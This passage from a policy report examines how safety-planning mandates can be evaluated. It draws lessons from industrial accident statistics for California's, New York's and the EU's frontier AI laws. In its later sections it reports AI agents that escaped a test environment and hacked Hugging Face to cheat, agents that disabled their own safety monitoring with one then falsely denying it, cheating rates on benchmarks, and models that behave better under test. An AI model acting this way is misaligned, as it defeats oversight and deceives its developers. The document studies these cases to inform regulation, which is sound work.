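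When accident losses are heavy-tailed, a law that has no effect can easily appear very beneficial or very harmful. Suppose an industry has 100 accidents in the five years before a law and 100 in the five years after. Each accident has a 99% chance of costing $1 million and a 1% chance of costing $1 billion, and the law changes nothing. The expected loss is about $11 million per accident. But a five-year period has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing no billion-dollar accident, in which case its average loss is $1 million. There is a 46% chance that this happens in exactly one of the two periods, which would make the average loss appear to rise about elevenfold or more, or fall by more than 90%.

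Counting events instead of losses gives steadier results, because a single disaster can't dominate them. *Lagging or leading?* (Yorio, Haas and colleagues, 2020) recorded only whether a US mine had any deaths in a year, so the 2010 disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine, which killed 29 people, counted the same as an accident that killed one. But with this method, a law that prevented only the largest disasters would appear to achieve very little.

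### Heinrich's triangle

A leading indicator is a frequent, milder event or condition that researchers measure in place of the rare harm it is thought to precede. The usual argument for counting small accidents comes from Herbert Heinrich, who claimed in the 1930s that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 incidents with no injury. Safety managers draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. If the ratio were fixed and the incidents had the same causes as the major injuries, halving the incidents would halve the major injuries, and researchers could study the incidents instead.

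*Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) describes two main criticisms of the triangle. Manuele argues that fatal accidents often aren't preceded by smaller ones, so preventing small accidents may not reduce deaths in proportion. Rebbitt points out that Heinrich's original data are lost and his categories were vague, so nobody can check his ratio.

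Yorio and Moore tested the idea with records from more than 25,000 US mines between 2000 and 2012. Mines with more incidents in one year were more likely to have a death in the next. The triangle also implies that this link weakens steadily from severe injuries to mild ones, but the researchers found that pattern only with some ways of classifying severity.

The later study by Yorio and colleagues covered 24,910 mines from 2006 to 2017. Each additional near miss raised the odds of a fatal accident the following year by about 3%, so ten more would raise them by about a third. Each injury that caused lost or restricted workdays raised the odds by 2%, and each less serious reportable injury by 4%. Permanently disabling injuries had no significant effect, although they are the closest to death in severity. In the earlier study, of the three kinds of injury, only permanently disabling ones predicted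 deaths. The two studies got these different results from overlapping samples, so the link between injuries and later deaths is evidently not robust.

The link with near misses appears in both studies, which makes sense because the near misses that US mines must report include roof falls, unplanned explosions and failures of hoisting equipment, all of which can kill. However, the 2020 models adjusted only for hours worked, so part of the link may reflect the difference between underground coal mines and gravel pits. That part wouldn't help show whether a law had made a given mine safer.

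In construction, recorded injuries can even give the wrong idea of where work is more dangerous. In *Measuring Workplace Risks across States*, an essay published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, Mendeloff and Gray compared 24 states from 1996 to 2014. States with more reported injuries tended to have fewer deaths, with a correlation of −0.37. Georgia's builders reported half as many serious injuries per worker as Wisconsin's, but their death rate was 2.5 times as high. With only 24 states, this correlation is borderline significant, though it was stronger in each half of the period.

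Mendeloff and Gray think employers in some states discourage injury reports and do less to prevent accidents. Workers' compensation rules probably contribute to the low reporting. Reported injury rates are 30% to 40% lower where injured workers must wait seven days for benefits than where they wait three. RAND's *States with Low Workplace Nonfatal Injury Rates Have High Fatality Rates* (2012) reports that the states with few reported injuries and many deaths tended to be in the South and to have lower wages and weaker unions.

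This has confused the debate over planning mandates. In 1999, opponents of a national rule on safety programmes noted that California, Washington and Oregon, which already had such rules, had more lost-workday injuries than average. They ignored the death rates, which were well below average in all three states. The injury figures were not good evidence against the rules, though the low death rates don't show that the rules saved lives, since those states differ from others in many ways.

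Injury rates are also very noisy for a single company. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) examines the total recordable incident rate (TRIR), the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked. It gives the example of a company with 7 recordable injuries in 980,000 hours, a rate of 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.69 to 2.95, so this rate is statistically indistinguishable from a larger company's rate of 0.8, which has an interval of 0.54 to 1.19.

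Hallowell and colleagues used data from ten construction companies and concluded that changes in the rate were 96% to 98% random and had no association with deaths. The second finding is only weak evidence that no link exists, because deaths are so rare that a real one would be hard to detect. The paper also reports 3.26 trillion hours of work over 15 years, which must be wrong because it would mean that the ten companies employed more than 100 million full-time workers.

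Much of this dispute comes from treating all small accidents alike. Yorio and colleagues cite Bellamy (2015), who studied 23,000 serious incidents and concluded that minor accidents provide information about the causes of major ones only when both involve the same type of hazard. So a small gas leak can warn of an explosion, unlike a worker's fall from a ladder.

Even within one type of hazard, the number of incidents can fall a lot while the risk of disaster barely changes. Suppose a plant has 100 leaks a year. Ninety are small, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing an explosion, and ten are large, each with a 1 in 100 chance. If a law eliminates half of the small leaks and none of the large ones, total leaks fall by 45% but the risk of an explosion falls by less than 1%. Researchers could avoid this problem by counting only large leaks, but with ten a year, they would need about 15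 years of data from before the law and 15 from after it to detect a 30% fall.

Surveys of workers and counts of safety activities are also possible indicators. Yorio and colleagues describe a study of 28 offshore oil installations by Kongsvik and colleagues. Workers' views of how seriously managers took safety predicted incidents over the next year, but incidents over the previous year also predicted those views. Lingard and colleagues similarly found that, on a large construction project, safety talks and audits predicted injuries and injuries predicted later talks and audits. A firm may therefore hold many safety meetings because it is careful or because it recently had many injuries.

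### The Baker panel at BP

In March 2005 an accident at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. On the Chemical Safety Board's recommendation, BP set up and paid for an independent panel, chaired by former Secretary of State James Baker, to examine safety at its five US refineries. The Baker panel (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety means preventing slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which mostly hurt one worker at a time. Process safety means preventing the leaks, excess pressure, corrosion and equipment failures that can lead to an explosion.

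BP had mainly used injury rates to measure both personal safety and process safety, and it took their improvement as a sign that process safety was acceptable. The panel found that it was not. Inspections and equipment tests were overdue, the same problems recurred in audit after audit, and all five refineries tolerated serious departures from safe practice. CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels* quotes the panel's overall finding of "material deficiencies" at the refineries.

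More data alone would not have solved the problem. BP tracked some measures related to process safety, but managers apparently didn't understand or accept what these implied about the risk of a major accident. The panel also thought BP's system probably led to under-reporting of incidents and near misses. Audits focused on whether the refineries had the management systems that the law required rather than whether those systems worked.

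The panel did its review after the disaster and had no comparable review of safer companies, so its findings can't show how well overdue inspections predict explosions. They are much stronger evidence that a company's injury rates can improve while its process safety is poor. A researcher who judged a planning mandate by BP's injury rates would have made the same mistake BP did. The Chemical Safety Board similarly advised regulators not to rely on traditional injury data when deciding which plants to inspect.

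### When harm falls and reports rise

Planning mandates often require firms to look for incidents and record them, so a mandate can raise the recorded number even if it makes the firm safer. Suppose an industry has 200 leaks a year and records 30% of them, or 60. If a new law cuts leaks by 25%, to 150, but better monitoring and training raise the share recorded to 50%, the official count rises by 25%, to 75.

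The number of reports is the number of true incidents multiplied by the share recorded. In this example, reports would rise if more than 40% of incidents were recorded, since 150 × 0.4 is 60. A fairly small improvement in recording can therefore hide a large improvement in safety.

Reporting can change just as sharply after a disaster. Yorio and colleagues found that mines reported 67% more near misses in the year after a fatal accident, but no more injuries of any kind. It seems more likely that miners became more willing to report than that conditions became more dangerous. Governments often pass planning laws after a disaster, so the rise in reports could look like an effect of the law.

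The bias can also make the law look more effective than it is. If inspectors punish firms for every recorded incident, firms have a reason to record fewer.

### Study designs and what they cost

Pooling data across countries is the most direct way to get more events. If one country has ten major chemical accidents in five years, fifteen similar countries together would have about 150, roughly the number needed to detect a 30% fall. But the countries would have to define a major accident the same way, and American and European reporting thresholds for chemical accidents have differed widely. Laws also differ between countries, so the result would average the effects of different mandates. And if each country adopts its law after a disaster, pooling won't remove regression to the mean.

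A phased start, like that of the ship safety code, can make a study fairer by providing a comparison group. If the law works, though, the sites with later start dates go without its protection for a while. The estimate is also less precise, because it depends on four counts instead of two and each adds random variation, so a study of rare disasters can be less likely to detect a real effect. By a similar calculation to the one above, detecting a 30% fall with two equal groups takes about 270 expected events per group in the first period. That is nearly four times as many across the industry as a simple before-and-after comparison needs.

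Because disasters are rare, researchers can use random audits to measure an earlier step instead, such as whether firms carry out their plans. About 170 audits before a law and 170 after would be enough to detect a rise in the share of sites with working alarms from 50% to 65%. The audits would mainly take inspectors' time. Researchers would still need other evidence, such as engineering tests, to estimate how many disasters the extra alarms prevent.

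Audits can also correct for changes in reporting. In the leak example, suppose auditors who search independently find 40 leaks a year. Before the law, 12 of those 40 are in the firms' records, which suggests that firms record 30% of leaks. With 60 recorded leaks, the estimated true total is 60 ÷ 0.3, or 200. After the law, 20 of the 40 are in the records, so with 75 recorded leaks the estimate is 75 ÷ 0.5, or 150. The estimate is too low if auditors and firms both tend to find the obvious leaks. The audits also have to begin before the law takes effect, which governments rarely arrange.

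Bayesian updating starts from a stated prior, which is a judgement, made before seeing the new data, of how likely each possible accident rate is. Suppose each firm has a 5% chance of an accident per year without the law, and an analyst thinks it equally likely that the law halves this rate or does nothing. The chance of no accidents in 24 firm-years is 54% if the law works and 29% if it doesn't. Observing no accidents would therefore modestly raise the probability that the law works, from 50% to 65%, although a significance test on the same data would find no statistically significant effect.

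The estimated disaster rate depends on the prior, particularly when there have been no disasters. Three standard priors, all meant to be neutral, put the expected yearly rate after 24 disaster-free firm-years at about 3.8%, 2% and zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* therefore recommends using a prior that reflects what people actually know. If evidence from a similar industry is treated as equivalent to one disaster in 50 firm-years, the estimate after 24 more disaster-free years is 1 in 74, or 1.4%. If it is treated as equivalent to one disaster in 10 firm-years, the estimate is 1 in 34, or 2.9%. Critics can then argue about whether the industries are similar, which is more useful than arguing about a neutral formula. But regulators and firms have an interest in different answers, so analysts should publish their priors before they see the data.

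When there is no similar industry to draw on, analysts can ask experts to estimate the rate of disasters with and without the law. Such estimates are fairly cheap and can take account of engineering knowledge that accident counts leave out. But the people who know the most about a hazard often work for the firms that create it, and because disasters are rare, analysts have few chances to check whose estimates are accurate. The result also depends on how analysts combine the estimates. If three experts put the yearly rate at 0.5%, 2% and 10%, the average is 4.2% and the geometric mean is 2.2%. Analysts can test the experts on related questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well, but someone who is good at predicting leaks may not be good at predicting explosions.

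## What carries over to laws on frontier AI safety plans

California and the European Union require the largest AI developers to write plans for preventing catastrophes and to follow them, and New York will do the same from January 2027. Some findings from older planning mandates seem to apply well to these laws, especially those on paper compliance and weak inspection. The estimated reductions in harm apply much less well, because they come from industries that had many firms and harms researchers could count, and where complying often saved firms money. No available figure shows whether AI developers' plans make a catastrophe less likely, but researchers could start measuring now whether developers follow their plans.

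### What the laws require

A frontier safety plan describes how a developer of the most capable AI models will assess and limit severe risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. California's law, SB 53, calls this document a frontier AI framework and requires it to cover ten subjects, including the capabilities the developer treats as dangerous, its safeguards, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models inside the company (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

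New York's RAISE Act originally differed from SB 53, but the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced its contents with a close copy of SB 53. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice. The code's safety chapter requires a written plan (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will presume that developers who follow the code comply with the Act, although the code includes a warning that following it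 isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must plan | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| Must they follow the plan? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they sign the code |
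| Who sees the plan? | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions | The EU's AI Office, without redactions |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Outside audit of compliance | No | No | No, though the code generally calls for outside evaluators to test models |
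| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

The EU reporting deadlines come from BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* and the fines from the European Commission's *Article 101*.

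An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement to meet opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Illinois has since adopted one. From 2028, large developers there must pay an independent auditor to check each year whether they comply with the state's law, and must publish a redacted copy of the findings, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

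### Enforcement so far

The EU has the strongest powers and has begun to use them. Three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September 2026, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

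California does not seem to have fined anyone under SB 53 yet. Only the attorney general can sue, and the law does not provide for inspections. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state must therefore rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. New York's law has no enforcement record because it is not yet in force.

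A developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion in the EU but at most $1 million per violation in California. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a firm carries out its plan if doing so costs less than the expected penalty. Suppose that following the plan would delay a launch and cost this developer $50 million. A $1 million fine wouldn't change its decision, even if the fine were certain. A 10% chance of the maximum EU fine would change it, because the expected penalty would be $150 million. Bad publicity may matter more to the developer than California's fine.

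Another gap appeared in July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment, used an unknown software flaw to reach the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on a test (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the break-in and that the senator who wrote the law calls that a mistake.

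The reason is probably SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. It covers incidents in which a stolen or uncontrolled model causes death or injury, a catastrophic risk causes harm, or a model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so most break-ins fall outside the definition. New York copied this definition. The EU's is broader, but Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post (Gao 2026, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai).

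### Which earlier results apply

**Number of firms.** Bennear could compare some 31,000 plants, but perhaps ten companies meet California's definition of a large developer. They also release the same models almost everywhere, so there is no group of similar unregulated developers to compare them with. The statistical methods behind the earlier estimates are therefore nearly useless here. But so few firms are easier to inspect, and rare inspections are one reason some of the earlier mandates achieved little. Cal/OSHA visits about 1% of California's workplaces a year, whereas an AI regulator could visit every large developer several times a year.

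Most of these companies also had plans before any law required them. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had already voluntarily adopted published frameworks. Ramirez Harrington found that planning duties did little to reduce pollution at large firms, which probably had plans already. This result seems more applicable to AI than the 30% average across all manufacturers. The AI laws' main effect is more likely to come from the duties they add to voluntary practice, which are to follow the plan, report incidents and not mislead the public.

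Solvent emissions and Salmonella in chicken are routine harms that can be measured. Frontier AI has routine harms too, such as agents that ignore instructions, but frontier AI safety plans are about events that have not happened. The sizes of the effects estimated for pollution, food and injuries therefore can't be applied to these plans. The nearest parallel is probably the study of US chemical plants, where worker injuries fell after plants filed their plans but accidents with off-site consequences did not.

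**Savings from compliance.** Massachusetts plants could save money by wasting less solvent, so a law could work by making them look for those savings. Some AI safety measures also pay for themselves. For example, customers dislike agents that cheat, and good security protects a developer's most valuable property. But a developer that holds back a profitable model loses revenue, especially if a competitor releases a similar one. The results of plan-only laws therefore apply less to the costliest promises, and evidence from enforced duties, such as California's safety citations and the compulsory pipeline inspections, applies more.

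**Inspectors' expertise.** Stan reports that the EU unit that evaluates models has 36 staff. California sends incident reports to its Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes, and New York is setting up an office in its financial regulator. Qualified people are scarce, and developers want to hire them too. Three people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing SB 53 (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), have since joined the Office of Emergency Services, Anthropic and OpenAI, respectively.

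The discouraging findings about paper compliance are more applicable to frontier AI because safety claims about models are harder to check. The regulator who approved a Gulf of Mexico spill plan that mentioned walruses could have looked up whether walruses live there. An official has no similarly simple way to check a developer's claim that a model falls below its threshold for dangerous capability.

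**Pace of change.** A gas pipe changes little in the year after an inspection, but an AI developer may release several models between the yearly reviews that SB 53 requires, each with abilities the last one lacked. The EU code deals with this better because it requires a new assessment as soon as a developer has reason to think its plan is inadequate. Rapid change also makes the earlier findings less applicable to AI, because most of the effects took years to appear. In Ontario's voluntary safety programme, the effect in manufacturing grew over four years, and an AI developer might rewrite its plan several times in that period.

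**Size of the worst case.** Even a small reduction in the risk of a huge loss can be worth a lot. If a mandate cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 1% to 0.9%, it would prevent $1 billion in expected losses a year, which is probably far more than the plans cost. But nine-tenths of the risk would remain. A 10% fall in workplace injuries is a success because society already lives with the rest, whereas a 10% fall in the risk of a catastrophe that could kill millions would be a reason to look for stronger measures as well.

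### What the plans contain

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the plans of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A plan that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%. Hardly any of the plans set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or specified when the company would stop developing a model.

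Low scores on a demanding checklist don't prove that the companies are careless, since a company may do more than it writes down, or less. But the gaps are in the parts of a plan that would cost the most to follow, as one would expect if firms leave out expensive commitments. Poor early plans are also common elsewhere, for example at US meat and poultry plants.

The Future of Life Institute reached a similar view in its *AI Safety Index* (July 2025). Its reviewers gave no company more than a D for planning how to keep control of AI at least as capable as humans. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+. These grades are weaker evidence than a checklist that others can reapply, because they reflect expert judgement and the institute campaigns for stricter control of AI.

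### Alleged breaches

The best-known dispute under SB 53 concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's plan required safeguards against the model acting on its own aims, and that OpenAI released it without them. OpenAI replied that its plan required those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods. It admitted the wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied.

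The dispute was over how to read one passage of a document that OpenAI wrote itself. Any law that requires firms to follow their own plans has this weakness, because a vague plan is harder to break. New York's law may help a little, since it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California's requires them to describe how they "approach" it.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking voluntary commitments it had made at a summit in Seoul, because it had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available weeks before publishing safety information about it. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. SB 53 would now settle this kind of dispute, because it requires a developer to publish its report no later than the day it deploys a new model. An outsider needs no special expertise to check whether a developer met that deadline.

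### Looser and tighter promises

Developers have revised their plans both to allow looser requirements and to cover more risks. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the decision publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its plan to cover models that manipulate people and models that resist correction or shutdown.

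Anthropic made the largest reversal. Since 2023 it had promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in February 2026, as TIME reported in *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told the magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. In the new version of its safety policy, Anthropic promised to publish regular reports on risk.

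SB 53 had been in force for less than two months at that point. Coglianese has warned that enforcing plans punishes firms for ambitious goals, and this looks like an example, but Anthropic blamed competition, and OpenAI had loosened its plan before SB 53 existed. Two cases are too few to tell whether the law made promises weaker, but it does let a developer lower its standards if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The EU code sets a floor by requiring plans to be at least "state-of-the-art", though that floor may fall if every developer loosens its plan.

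### What incidents and tests can measure

By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). This is more than SB 53 requires and is valuable evidence about how things go wrong. In two later cases, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). The case with the false denial comes close to SB 53's category of models that deceive their developer, but it belongs there only if the deception materially raised the risk of a catastrophe, and the developer is the first to judge that.

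The number of published cases is a poor measure of safety, because a developer that notices and publishes most of its agents' misbehaviour will look worse than one that notices little and publishes nothing. The count also depends on how many agents a developer runs, so it could rise quickly even if each agent became safer.

California's official figures will not help much either. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the critical incidents it has reviewed, but the law defines these so narrowly that there may be few or none to report. The office must also combine and anonymise the incidents, so nobody will be able to link one to a particular plan.

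Outside tests are fairer because every model gets the same tasks. The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) recorded how often agents cheated across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

One Google model had one of the lower rates, and another had the highest, nearly eight times as high. That gap would be surprising if a company's safety plan largely determined how its models behave. It probably has more to do with how Google trained each model. A study that compared companies' plans with test scores from only one model per company would miss this.

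Neither measure shows how likely a catastrophe is. Research on industrial accidents suggests that small failures predict large ones only when both come from the same type of hazard. An agent that cheats on a task may well be a warning about models that escape control, since both involve getting round a restriction. It is very weak evidence of whether a model would help a terrorist grow a virus, because an obedient model might do that too. A model may also behave better in a test than in use, if it can tell the difference.

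A clean record is no more informative. If ten developers operate for three years without a catastrophe, the data still can't rule out a yearly risk of nearly 10% for each developer, and that calculation assumes their models stay the same.

### The case for planning duties

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, Not Guardrails*, argue that planning mandates suit AI better than prescriptive rules do, because AI has too many forms and uses, and changes too quickly, for a regulator to know where to put fixed guardrails. They compare planning mandates to a leash, which lets the developer explore but keeps it under control. They add that these mandates protect people only if there is active oversight.

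The standard argument for planning mandates fits AI well, because officials can't easily measure the outcome, no known piece of equipment solves the problem, and developers know far more about their models than anyone else. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly argues that lawmakers should begin by making developers disclose what they do, because detailed rules can't keep up with AI. Legislators seem to agree. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says a consensus on safety frameworks is emerging in American states and abroad, even though the US government has opposed state laws on frontier AI.

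Singer and colleagues offer another argument for SB 53, which doesn't depend on the plans reducing harm straight away. Lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act early, but may be too late if they wait. SB 53 requires developers to disclose what they do and find, so lawmakers can base later laws on better evidence. If that is the aim, SB 53's success depends partly on what officials learn from it. Massachusetts' chemical reports are an encouraging precedent, because researchers can still use them to study the programme more than 30 years later. But Singer and colleagues also say that California needs more information about serious incidents and more capacity to evaluate models, so the law doesn't yet supply all the evidence it was meant to.

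### The case that the evidence does not transfer

A sceptic could accept every result from the other industries and still argue that we can learn nothing about AI from them. Unlike a hazardous solvent, an AI model might behave well because it recognises a test, and OpenAI's agents have already interfered with monitoring. A safeguard that works against an accident may therefore fail against a capable model. The industries in the studies also knew their hazards. Engineers understood corrosion long before operators had to plan for it, whereas AI developers are planning for some failures that nobody has seen.

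Competitive pressure differs too. A pipeline operator that pauses to dig up a pipe doesn't lose its market to a faster rival. AI developers say they could lose theirs by pausing, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have made competitors' behaviour a factor in their safety decisions.

These are good reasons not to apply the 30% fall in toxic releases, or any other figure, to AI. They are weaker reasons to dismiss the findings about how plans fail. PG&E relied on a false record, ships' officers filled in forms for work already done, and auditors checked the forms. Those failures came from people who were under pressure of time and money and knew more than their inspectors, which is also true of people at AI companies. The new difficulties mostly add ways for plans to fail. The main exception is the small number of developers, which makes close supervision affordable.

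So the earlier evidence is probably more useful for designing and enforcing an AI planning law than for predicting how much harm the law will prevent.

### Outside testing and resident evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would go well beyond written plans. It would require risk assessments, outside tests and evaluators who work inside the companies. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would serve the companies it regulates.

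Sacks's objection deserves some weight, since large developers can afford to comply with rules that might exclude smaller ones. But the earlier evidence independently supports some of these ideas. On gas pipelines, the results were best for defects covered by fixed inspection and repair duties. A compulsory waiting period would be a similar fixed duty, because a developer could not use its own plan to avoid it.

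Resident evaluators would learn things that occasional visitors could not, but being present is not enough. US meat plants had government inspectors on site every day and still wrote incomplete hazard analyses. Evaluators would also need the right to see internal tests and talk to staff, and somebody to act on what they find. Someone other than the developer should choose and pay them, as the Gujarat trial suggests.

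California legislators are considering versions of these ideas. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) describes a proposal to station independent auditors at the companies that build the most advanced models. Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026) reviews two bills from 7 December. AB 1 would strengthen SB 53, and SB 27 would set minimum spending on safety, limit the computing power developers use for AI research and delay the use of new models in that research. California's attorney general has helped introduce a bill with AI "speed limits", according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). None of these proposals is law, and they may change a good deal.

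### An evaluation that could begin now

It is too late to record what developers did before the California and EU laws took effect, although old versions of the published plans survive. A few weeks remain to do this for New York's law and a year for the Illinois audits.

The first step is to turn each plan into a list of promises that someone could check, such as "test every new model for cyberattack skills before release". Two people would do this separately for every published version and compare their lists. Comparing versions would then show whether developers' promises become looser or tighter after each law takes effect, and whether they become vaguer, which may be the more likely response to enforcement.

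The next step is to find out whether developers keep their promises. About ten developers are too few to learn much from auditing a random subset and comparing them with the rest, but evaluators could randomly select promises instead. Suppose each of ten developers has 40 checkable promises. Evaluators randomly pick 20 from each developer, make surprise checks on them during the first year, and then check all 400 at the end. If developers have kept 65% of the promises that faced surprise checks and 50% of the others, the checks probably caused the gap, and 200 promises in each group are enough to detect it. Because each developer has promises in both groups, differences between companies cancel out.

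The design could understate or overstate the effect of checks. A developer that gets a surprise check may work harder to keep all its promises, including the unchecked ones, which would hide part of the effect. Or it may move staff from promises it thinks won't be inspected to those it knows evaluators are watching, which would exaggerate the effect. Evaluators could look for either problem by comparing how well the developer keeps its unchecked promises with its record before the trial.

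Incident counts need a correction for the share of incidents that developers notice. Testers could plant harmless rule-breaking among the actions of a developer's own agents and measure what share the developer's monitors catch. If the monitors catch 60 of 100 planted cases and record 90 real ones, the true number is about 150 (90 ÷ 0.6). Planted cases may be easier to spot than violations a model is trying to hide, so the estimates would still be somewhat low.

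Tests like Gray Swan's would provide a third measure. Cheating is common enough that about 1,700 runs of each version of a model would usually detect a fall from 8% to 5.6%. If a model cheated in only 0.8% of runs, detecting the same proportional fall would take about 18,000 runs of each version. But repeating 25 scenarios thousands of times mostly gives a precise estimate of cheating in those 25, so testers need many more scenarios, and they need to keep some secret so that developers can't train on them.

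Access is the main obstacle. The EU's AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models, so it could run most of this programme if it had the staff. New York's new office can write rules on further reporting. California has no equivalent power, so it would need developers' cooperation or a new law. A federal law could also override the state laws before they produce results, so developers and evaluators should agree beforehand to keep collecting the data if that happens.

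Even a successful evaluation would not show how much keeping these promises reduces the risk of catastrophe. Experts would have to estimate that for each safeguard, and they should publish their estimates before the first audit results come in. If surprise checks then showed that developers had neglected the safeguards the experts thought most important, regulators would know what to enforce first without waiting for a disaster.
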